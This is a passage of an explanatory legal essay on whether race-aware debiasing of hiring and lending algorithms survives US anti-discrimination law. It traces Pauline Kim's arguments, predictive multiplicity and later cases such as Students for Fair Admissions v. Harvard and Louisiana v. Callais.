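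*Race-Aware Algorithms* cites two experiments on how unstable individual results can be. Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson (2021) found that removing one person from a model's training data could change the results for up to 7% of the data, including some cases in which the model had been highly confident. Larger datasets and more accurate models did not consistently reduce the problem. Andrew Estornell and colleagues, including Kim, kept the dataset and the learning method fixed and varied only the random draw of records for training. They found significant variation in individuals' results before imposing any fairness constraint.

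An invented example shows why this matters in court. The sales company from the previous section, which has 200 Black and 800 white applicants for 100 interviews, trains five models. Each makes correct predictions for 80% of the past employees in its test records. Tom, a white applicant, gets an interview under three of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Black applicants interviewed | Is Tom interviewed? |
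|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12 | Yes |
| B | 80% | 13 | Yes |
| C | 80% | 14 | No |
| D | 80% | 12 | Yes |
| E | 80% | 17 | No |

The company picks E because it has the smallest racial gap, and Tom sues. If the company would otherwise have picked A, Tom lost the interview because of its concern about race. If it would otherwise have picked C, perhaps because C was the cheapest to run, he would not have been interviewed anyway. Kim would say that the company changed Tom's odds, as an employer does when it advertises more widely, and that worse odds are not disparate treatment. She adds that a race-aware model may improve the odds of other white applicants.

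But a plaintiff can sometimes win despite this uncertainty, because civil cases generally require proof only that something is more likely than not. If the company would otherwise have chosen among the five at random, Tom had a 60% chance of an interview, which might be enough. Kim answers that nobody can calculate such odds across all the models a company might plausibly have built. That would be an obstacle for Tom, who has to prove his case, but it matters less for an applicant whom almost any sensible model would have selected. In Black and Fredrikson's experiment, at least 93% of results did not depend on any one person's record. Kim reasons that bigger design choices would change more results. She is probably right, but neither experiment measured how many.

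Her reply is also much weaker if a finished model existed before the designers added the constraint. The but-for test concerns what this employer would otherwise have done, and a company that was about to use model A would have used it, even though model B was just as good. New Haven's ranking of its firefighters was also only one of several possible rankings. A witness described another way to calculate the scores that would have let the city consider Black candidates for the open positions. The U.S. Supreme Court still readily decided that the high scorers on the actual exam had lost out because of race.

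Early in a project, a designer could plausibly answer that a test version is not final and that further adjustments would have changed the results anyway. That answer is hard to believe once a company has used the model to choose applicants for a year. Awkwardly, a company therefore has a better causation defense if it considers race from the start than if it discovers a problem by auditing a model in use.

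Predictive multiplicity may be more useful for the strong-basis defense that Bent doubted. If E is as accurate as A and has a smaller racial gap, E may be the equally valid, less discriminatory alternative that New Haven could not identify. Bent is right that adding a constraint cannot improve on the most accurate model possible, but when several models are equally accurate, reducing the gap may not reduce accuracy. A company that recorded the comparison would have evidence that keeping A was legally risky.

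### The motivating-factor standard

All of this concerns but-for causation. Kim describes Title VII's easier motivating-factor standard without applying it to algorithms. Under that standard, Tom would not need to know which model the company would otherwise have used. He could point to notes in which the designers said they chose E for its racial results.

Predictive multiplicity would help Tom. To avoid damages, the company would have to prove that it would have rejected him anyway, and it couldn't prove that if nobody can say which model it would otherwise have used.

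Kim's better answer comes from the recruitment cases, in which courts distinguished wanting a fairer procedure from rejecting an individual because of race. She also observes in a footnote that the motivating-factor provision, which Congress added in 1991, does not appear to have changed how courts treat affirmative action or diversity plans. The same law preserved valid affirmative action plans, but that protection suits Bent's approach better than hers, because an employer that denies having such a plan can rely on that protection only as a fallback.

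### Ho and Xiang on government algorithms

Public bodies also have to satisfy the Equal Protection Clause. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that courts would probably treat the leading methods of algorithmic fairness as affirmative action and apply strict scrutiny. They relied mainly on two Supreme Court decisions about admissions at the University of Michigan. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court struck down an undergraduate system that gave underrepresented minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), it upheld the law school's policy, which considered race as part of an individual review without assigning it points. An algorithm has to assign numbers, so it looks more like the system the Court rejected. Ho and Xiang doubted that making race one input among many would help, because the undergraduate system had also counted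 grades, test scores and other factors.

They also doubted that accuracy would make a model legal. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women, even though about 2% of the young men had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of the young women. This is a problem for Kim's argument that a model may use race to interpret a defendant's housing situation, especially since courts review the use of race more strictly than the use of sex. She could reply that the drinking law burdened all young men, whereas her model does not consistently favor one group.

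Ho and Xiang nevertheless wanted governments to be able to correct their algorithms, and they found a defense in cases about public contracts. Courts have allowed explicit numerical preferences in contracting, such as a price adjustment that lets minority-owned firms win with higher bids. The government must have a strong basis in evidence that it helped cause the disparity and must fit the remedy to the harm. The Supreme Court took the evidence standard in *Ricci* from constitutional cases of this kind. Ho and Xiang suggested that if Michigan could show that its past practices, such as preferences for the children of alumni, had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it might have grounds for adding 20 points to their scores.

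This approach requires designers to investigate why groups differ before deciding how large a correction to make. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed separate risk models for men and women because a single model would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Ho and Xiang pointed out that courts might have been more lenient toward women. If so, part of the recorded difference would reflect bias, and a separate model for women would preserve it.

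Kim objects that a public body can rarely prove its own past discrimination. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), proving that the government discriminated requires showing a discriminatory purpose, not just a statistical disparity. Evidence of purpose becomes harder to find as openly discriminatory policies recede into the past. Officials also have little reason to look for it, because it could expose them to lawsuits. Kim adds that many models are faulty for reasons unrelated to anyone's past intentions. If a benefits agency finds that its algorithm wrongly rejects Black claimants because it has poor data about them, she thinks the agency should be able to fix the data without first proving that it once discriminated on purpose.

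Ho and Xiang had conceded much of this. In their example, an agency that trains a hiring algorithm on a technology company's records would struggle to show that it was responsible for the company's biases. They hoped that historical research on the government's role in segregating housing would help. They also cited *Croson*, in which the Court suggested that a government could act if it had been a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market. But even in contracting, governments have often failed to produce good enough evidence. In a suit by Rothe Development, a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department program of price adjustments because the studies behind it were too weak. A local benefits office with a faulty algorithm probably couldn't meet the standard either.

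## The argument after Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard

Kim published *Race-Aware Algorithms* before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA), and the article ends with her predictions about the case. The challengers had asked the justices to overrule *Grutter*, and she suspected that they might. She thought the effect on algorithms would depend mainly on the Court's reasoning. She considered it unlikely that the Court would subject every decision involving race consciousness at any point to strict scrutiny, because that would unsettle much of civil rights law and make courts supervise routine policy choices. She expected a ruling specific to higher education, which would leave room for debiasing.

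In June 2023 the Supreme Court held that the admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers institutions receiving federal money. According to *The Goose and the Gander*, a comment in the *Texas Law Review*, the Court in effect overruled its earlier admissions cases without expressly saying so.

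### What the Court objected to

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that race had been "a determinative tip" for some applicants, meaning it decided whether they got in. Harvard Magazine's *After Affirmative Action* (2023) recounts that he rejected Harvard's distinction between a plus for some applicants and a penalty for others because "College admissions are zero-sum." He also objected that the universities were stereotyping applicants by assuming that race in itself told them something about a person. Universities could still consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected her life, but they could not use essays or other means to rebuild the system the Court had just struck down. Quoting an 1867 decision, Roberts wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly."

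As Kim predicted, the Court did not forbid all race consciousness, and its holding concerns admissions. But Roberts based that holding on general principles of equal protection that apply well beyond universities.

The methods she considered safest fit those principles best. A designer who replaces a bad target or repairs faulty records gives no applicant an advantage based on race. SFFA poses more of a problem for her defense of models that use a person's race to make predictions, such as the one that gives unstable housing less weight for Black defendants. Kim could say that the difference reflects evidence rather than a stereotype and that neither group consistently gains. But the model still infers something about a defendant from his race, whether or not it is true of him. Roberts also called some of the universities' racial categories overbroad or arbitrary, and a model that takes race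 as an input needs similar categories.

The warning about indirect means is a problem for disparate learning processes, which use race in training and then withhold it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, points out that a lending algorithm can exclude race and still deny loans to people who attended a particular high school. A court worried about such evasion might be equally suspicious of software that finds proxies to raise Black applicants' scores.

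SFFA also weakens one of Kim's arguments about harm. She reasons that a rejected applicant lost nothing because he was never entitled to a particular model. But no applicant was entitled to a place at Harvard either, and the Court still ruled against its admissions program. After SFFA, her better argument is that the designers applied the same model to everyone and decided no individual case by race.

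### The damage to the affirmative action defense

The decision left Kim's argument intact because the Court had no reason to consider it. Harvard and the University of North Carolina openly took each applicant's race into account, so the justices did not have to decide when race consciousness becomes racial classification.

The decision did more damage to the defenses that Bent, Ho and Xiang proposed. Roberts recognized very few interests that could justify a racial classification, and the one relevant here is remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Ho and Xiang had suggested that Michigan might offset the effects of its preference for the children of alumni. That aim would no longer justify a racial classification unless the preference was itself illegal.

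SFFA did not interpret Title VII, so it left *Weber* and *Johnson* in place, along with Bent's defense for private employers. But Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in a concurrence that Title VI and Title VII use much the same words, and he read Title VI to forbid treating anyone worse even partly because of race, whatever the motive. If a majority read Title VII that way, the Weber-Johnson test would be hard to defend. Kim had treated affirmative action as a fallback, so weakening it would make her first question, whether a correction is discrimination at all, more important.

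### Kim's later work

Kim and four coauthors returned to that question in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024). The article argues that because of predictive multiplicity, a model with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate alternative with a smaller disparity. Developers are unlikely to find it by accident, since each design choice rules out other models they might have built. The article therefore proposes that employers, lenders and landlords have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for such an alternative before they use a model with a disparate impact. A company that was sued would have to show that it had searched. This would spare rejected applicants from having to find the better model themselves, which they could rarely do without the company's data and computing power.

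Searching for less discriminatory alternatives would not justify every model. Tenant-screening systems rely mainly on criminal, eviction and credit records, and Black and colleagues think past discrimination has shaped these records so much that landlords should stop using the models altogether. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, also caution that applying the idea to algorithms raises "thorny challenges." Barocas co-wrote both papers.

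Black and colleagues defend the search first by noting that SFFA was a constitutional case and does not directly govern private companies. They then argue that even a public body could conduct the search. The developer compares several finished models, which typically do not receive race as an input, and tests them on historical records. SFFA described universities that reviewed the racial makeup of a tentatively admitted class, when race could still turn an acceptance into a rejection. A lender that checks its model on past borrowers and adopts a fairer one for future applicants does not reverse anyone's result. Since the models perform equally well, the lender also does not pass over a better model because of race.

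This position is narrower than Kim's in 2022, when she also defended some models that use race at prediction time, so it is easier to reconcile with SFFA. But the authors also go further than Kim's earlier article, which was about what designers may choose to do, by arguing for what the law should require of them. A statute or court ruling that compels a private company's choice involves the Equal Protection Clause, while the company's own choice does not. The authors reply that the duty requires only a reasonable search and never a racially balanced model.

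In an op-ed in *The Hill*, Kim also criticized the Trump administration's efforts to weaken disparate impact doctrine. Her law school summarized the op-ed in *Daniel Noyes Kirby Professor of Law Pauline Kim Authors Op-Ed* (WashU Law, 2025).

### Neutral means and racial aims

When a developer searches for a fairer model, the chosen model treats everyone the same, but the developer chooses it partly for its racial results. Black and colleagues draw on the law professor Sonja Starr to argue that this is lawful. Starr distinguishes two kinds of colorblindness. One requires the government to use race-neutral means, and the other would forbid it from even trying to reduce a racial disparity. She argues that SFFA imposed only the first. Black and colleagues also cite scholars, including Deborah Hellman, who have observed that governments often take race into account without triggering strict scrutiny.

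The U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to rule on the distinction in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, had dropped its entrance exam and guaranteed places to the top 1.5% of students at each local middle school. Officials wanted a more diverse student body, but evaluators did not know applicants' race. The Asian American share of admission offers fell from 73% to 54% in a year. A federal appeals court upheld the policy, noting that Asian Americans still made up a larger share of those offered admission than of those who applied.

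In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He argued that a neutral policy can be intentional discrimination if officials adopt it to change a school's racial composition. He also argued that the appeals court had allowed officials to discriminate against any group that remained successful.

The sales company faces the same dispute when it replaces model A with model E. It interviews five more Black applicants and five fewer white ones, but it still interviews white applicants at a higher rate, 10.4% against 8.5%. The appeals court's reasoning would help the company, while Alito's would help the five white applicants who lose interviews.

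Under existing constitutional doctrine, the government has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts "because of" the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A public employer could say that it wanted to remove an unfair obstacle for Black applicants and regretted any loss to others. Alito's side would answer that when places are limited, changing the racial balance means reducing another group's share. The denial of review did not settle this dispute, since it sets no precedent and only two justices publicly objected to it. Kim presents evidence that courts have long tolerated such policies, but that history would carry little weight with justices who think the courts were wrong.

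### Reduced odds after Muldrow and Ames

The interpretation of Title VII has changed too. Kim compares a debiased model to wider recruitment, which reduces an applicant's odds without giving him a legal claim. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant said her department transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular schedule and take-home car. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she needed to show only "some harm" to a term or condition of her employment, not significant harm.

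After *Muldrow*, an applicant could argue that worse odds are "some harm." Tom, the white applicant who sued the sales company in the earlier example, doesn't need that argument because he lost the interview itself. His difficulty is proving that he lost it because of race, and *Muldrow* did not make that easier. The decision may matter more to current employees, for instance if a debiased model moves someone to a worse shift at the same pay.

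In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said she had lost a promotion and then her position because of her sexual orientation. Several appeals courts had required plaintiffs from majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects every individual equally.

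Kim's argument never relied on a tougher standard for white plaintiffs, so *Ames* leaves most of it intact. But the decision undercuts her observation that a race-aware model may improve the odds of other white applicants. If the statute protects individuals, an employer can't defeat Tom's claim by showing that those applicants benefited. More lawsuits like his will probably get past the early stages, which matters for Bent's proposal to rerun an employer's program without its constraint.

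### From voting districts to employment

The largest threat to Kim's position is an argument in Justice Scalia's *Ricci* concurrence. Disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales," he wrote, because it makes employers evaluate the racial results of their policies and act on them. He considered such decisions discriminatory and reasoned that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so either. He predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection," though he allowed that disparate impact might survive as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination.

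The Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 29, 2026) brought that argument closer to success. Louisiana had added a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal judge found that its previous map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended Section 2 in 1982 so that voters could challenge a map for its results without proving a discriminatory purpose. As the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* explains, the Court held that a state violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Section 2 therefore did not require the new district, and Louisiana had no compelling reason to use race in drawing it.

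Five weeks later, in an unsigned order applying the decision, a majority referred to "our colorblind Constitution." Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, report that no majority had previously used the phrase approvingly. They acknowledge that *Callais* did not change Title VII, but ask why disparate impact in employment should fare better, given that Congress had so clearly told states to consider racial effects in voting.

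The Trump administration applied the decision to employment. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* at the request of Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone and so push employers into decisions based on race. Under the opinion's narrower reading of Title VII, an employer needs only a rational business purpose for a practice, while a plaintiff must prove that the practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller disparity.

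One sentence in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion directly contradicts Kim by treating "facially race-neutral actions" as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. The office supports this with a few words from *Callais* about race playing "a role" in a government decision, and with Justice Alito's dissent in *Coalition for TJ*, which has no force as precedent. The office does not mention Justice Kennedy's passage in *Ricci* on designing a fair test in advance, Kim's best support in that case.

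The constitutional objection also depends on Kim's threshold question, whether changing a model for everyone is discrimination at all. If it is not, a law that encourages employers to make such changes does not compel them to discriminate. The opinion rests on the opposite assumption, describing corrective steps as "race-conscious—and thus racially discriminatory."

The two halves of the opinion are also hard to reconcile. Suppose the sales company learns that model E is as accurate and as cheap as model A and has a smaller racial gap. If it keeps A, the Office of Legal Counsel would allow a court to infer that its business reason is a pretext for discrimination. If it switches to E to narrow the gap, the office would call that intentional discrimination against white applicants. The company could avoid this conflict by finding a nonracial reason to prefer E, or by never comparing the models,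 which is the opposite of what Kim and her coauthors want.

### The guidelines Bent relied on

The Office of Legal Counsel also concludes that the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, on which Bent had based part of his defense, are unlawful. It objects that they require less evidence than *Ricci* does, encourage employers to make up for discrimination by others, and permit racial goals with no end date.

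The opinion is more cautious about *Weber* and *Johnson*. It lists arguments that "some might" make against them, including the logic of *Ames* and *SFFA*, but it doesn't say they have been overruled, which only the Supreme Court can do. It also states that nothing in Title VII authorizes racial preferences, and cites the provision that employers need not grant them. The *Weber* majority drew the opposite conclusion from that provision.

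The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII. Lucas welcomed the opinion in a statement the Justice Department published the same day, saying it would clarify the constitutional limits of such claims. CBS News expected the opinion to make claims filed with the EEOC harder to win.

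The Justice Department's opinion may matter more in practice. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised employers to review their voluntary affirmative action plans, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could complicate decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for disparate impact. Kim feared in 2022 that legal doubt would discourage employers from examining their algorithms. The opinion also reduces their legal motive to correct any bias they find. If courts adopted its reading of Title VII, the *Ricci* defense would also be available less often, because few employers could show a strong basis in evidence that they would otherwise be liable.

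### Could a court forbid the correction itself?

Banks and colleagues apply the new reasoning to debiasing. They imagine an employer that finds a large racial gap in its screening model and either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They warn that a court following the reasoning of *Ricci* could view either step as racially discriminatory, and that *Callais* points toward allowing race-conscious action only against intentional discrimination. They think the doctrine could develop this way, but they oppose that result.

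Their warning covers methods that Kim considers among the safest, since reweighting is a common way to repair unrepresentative data. But they concede in a footnote that courts might read *Ricci* narrowly, as Kim does. The second model in their example is also less accurate, and an employer that gives up accuracy has to explain why. Its only explanation may be race, which makes the model easier to attack than the alternatives Black and colleagues have in mind.

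Scholars disagree about how often employers would face that choice. Banks and colleagues expect more conflict between accuracy and equality as models get better at detecting real differences that result from inequality. Kim and her coauthors think an equally accurate, less discriminatory model is nearly always available. Both could be right, because a developer may be able to narrow a gap, but not close it, without losing accuracy.

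Banks and colleagues cite Kim for the view that race-aware debiasing does not involve racial classification. That summary omits her exceptions for fixed proportions and for some uses of race at prediction time. A court could therefore reject this broad claim and still accept her narrower one.

State laws against algorithmic discrimination may also bring the issue to court. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* describes an April 2025 order that told the Attorney General to look for "constitutional infirmities" in state disparate impact laws, and a December 2025 order that created a task force to sue over state regulation of AI. Frazier's *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* (2025) argues that the December order distorts how AI models work. A plaintiff suing under the Equal Protection Clause could use Scalia's argument to claim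 that a state forces companies to discriminate when it makes them prevent unequal results. The state could answer with Kim's distinction if companies can comply without quotas or separate treatment by race.

In 2024, Black and colleagues wrote that no court had yet addressed their proposed duty to search. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a prominent case about hiring software, the plaintiff claims that screening tools were biased against him. A court could decide his case without ruling on what a company may do to correct such a tool.
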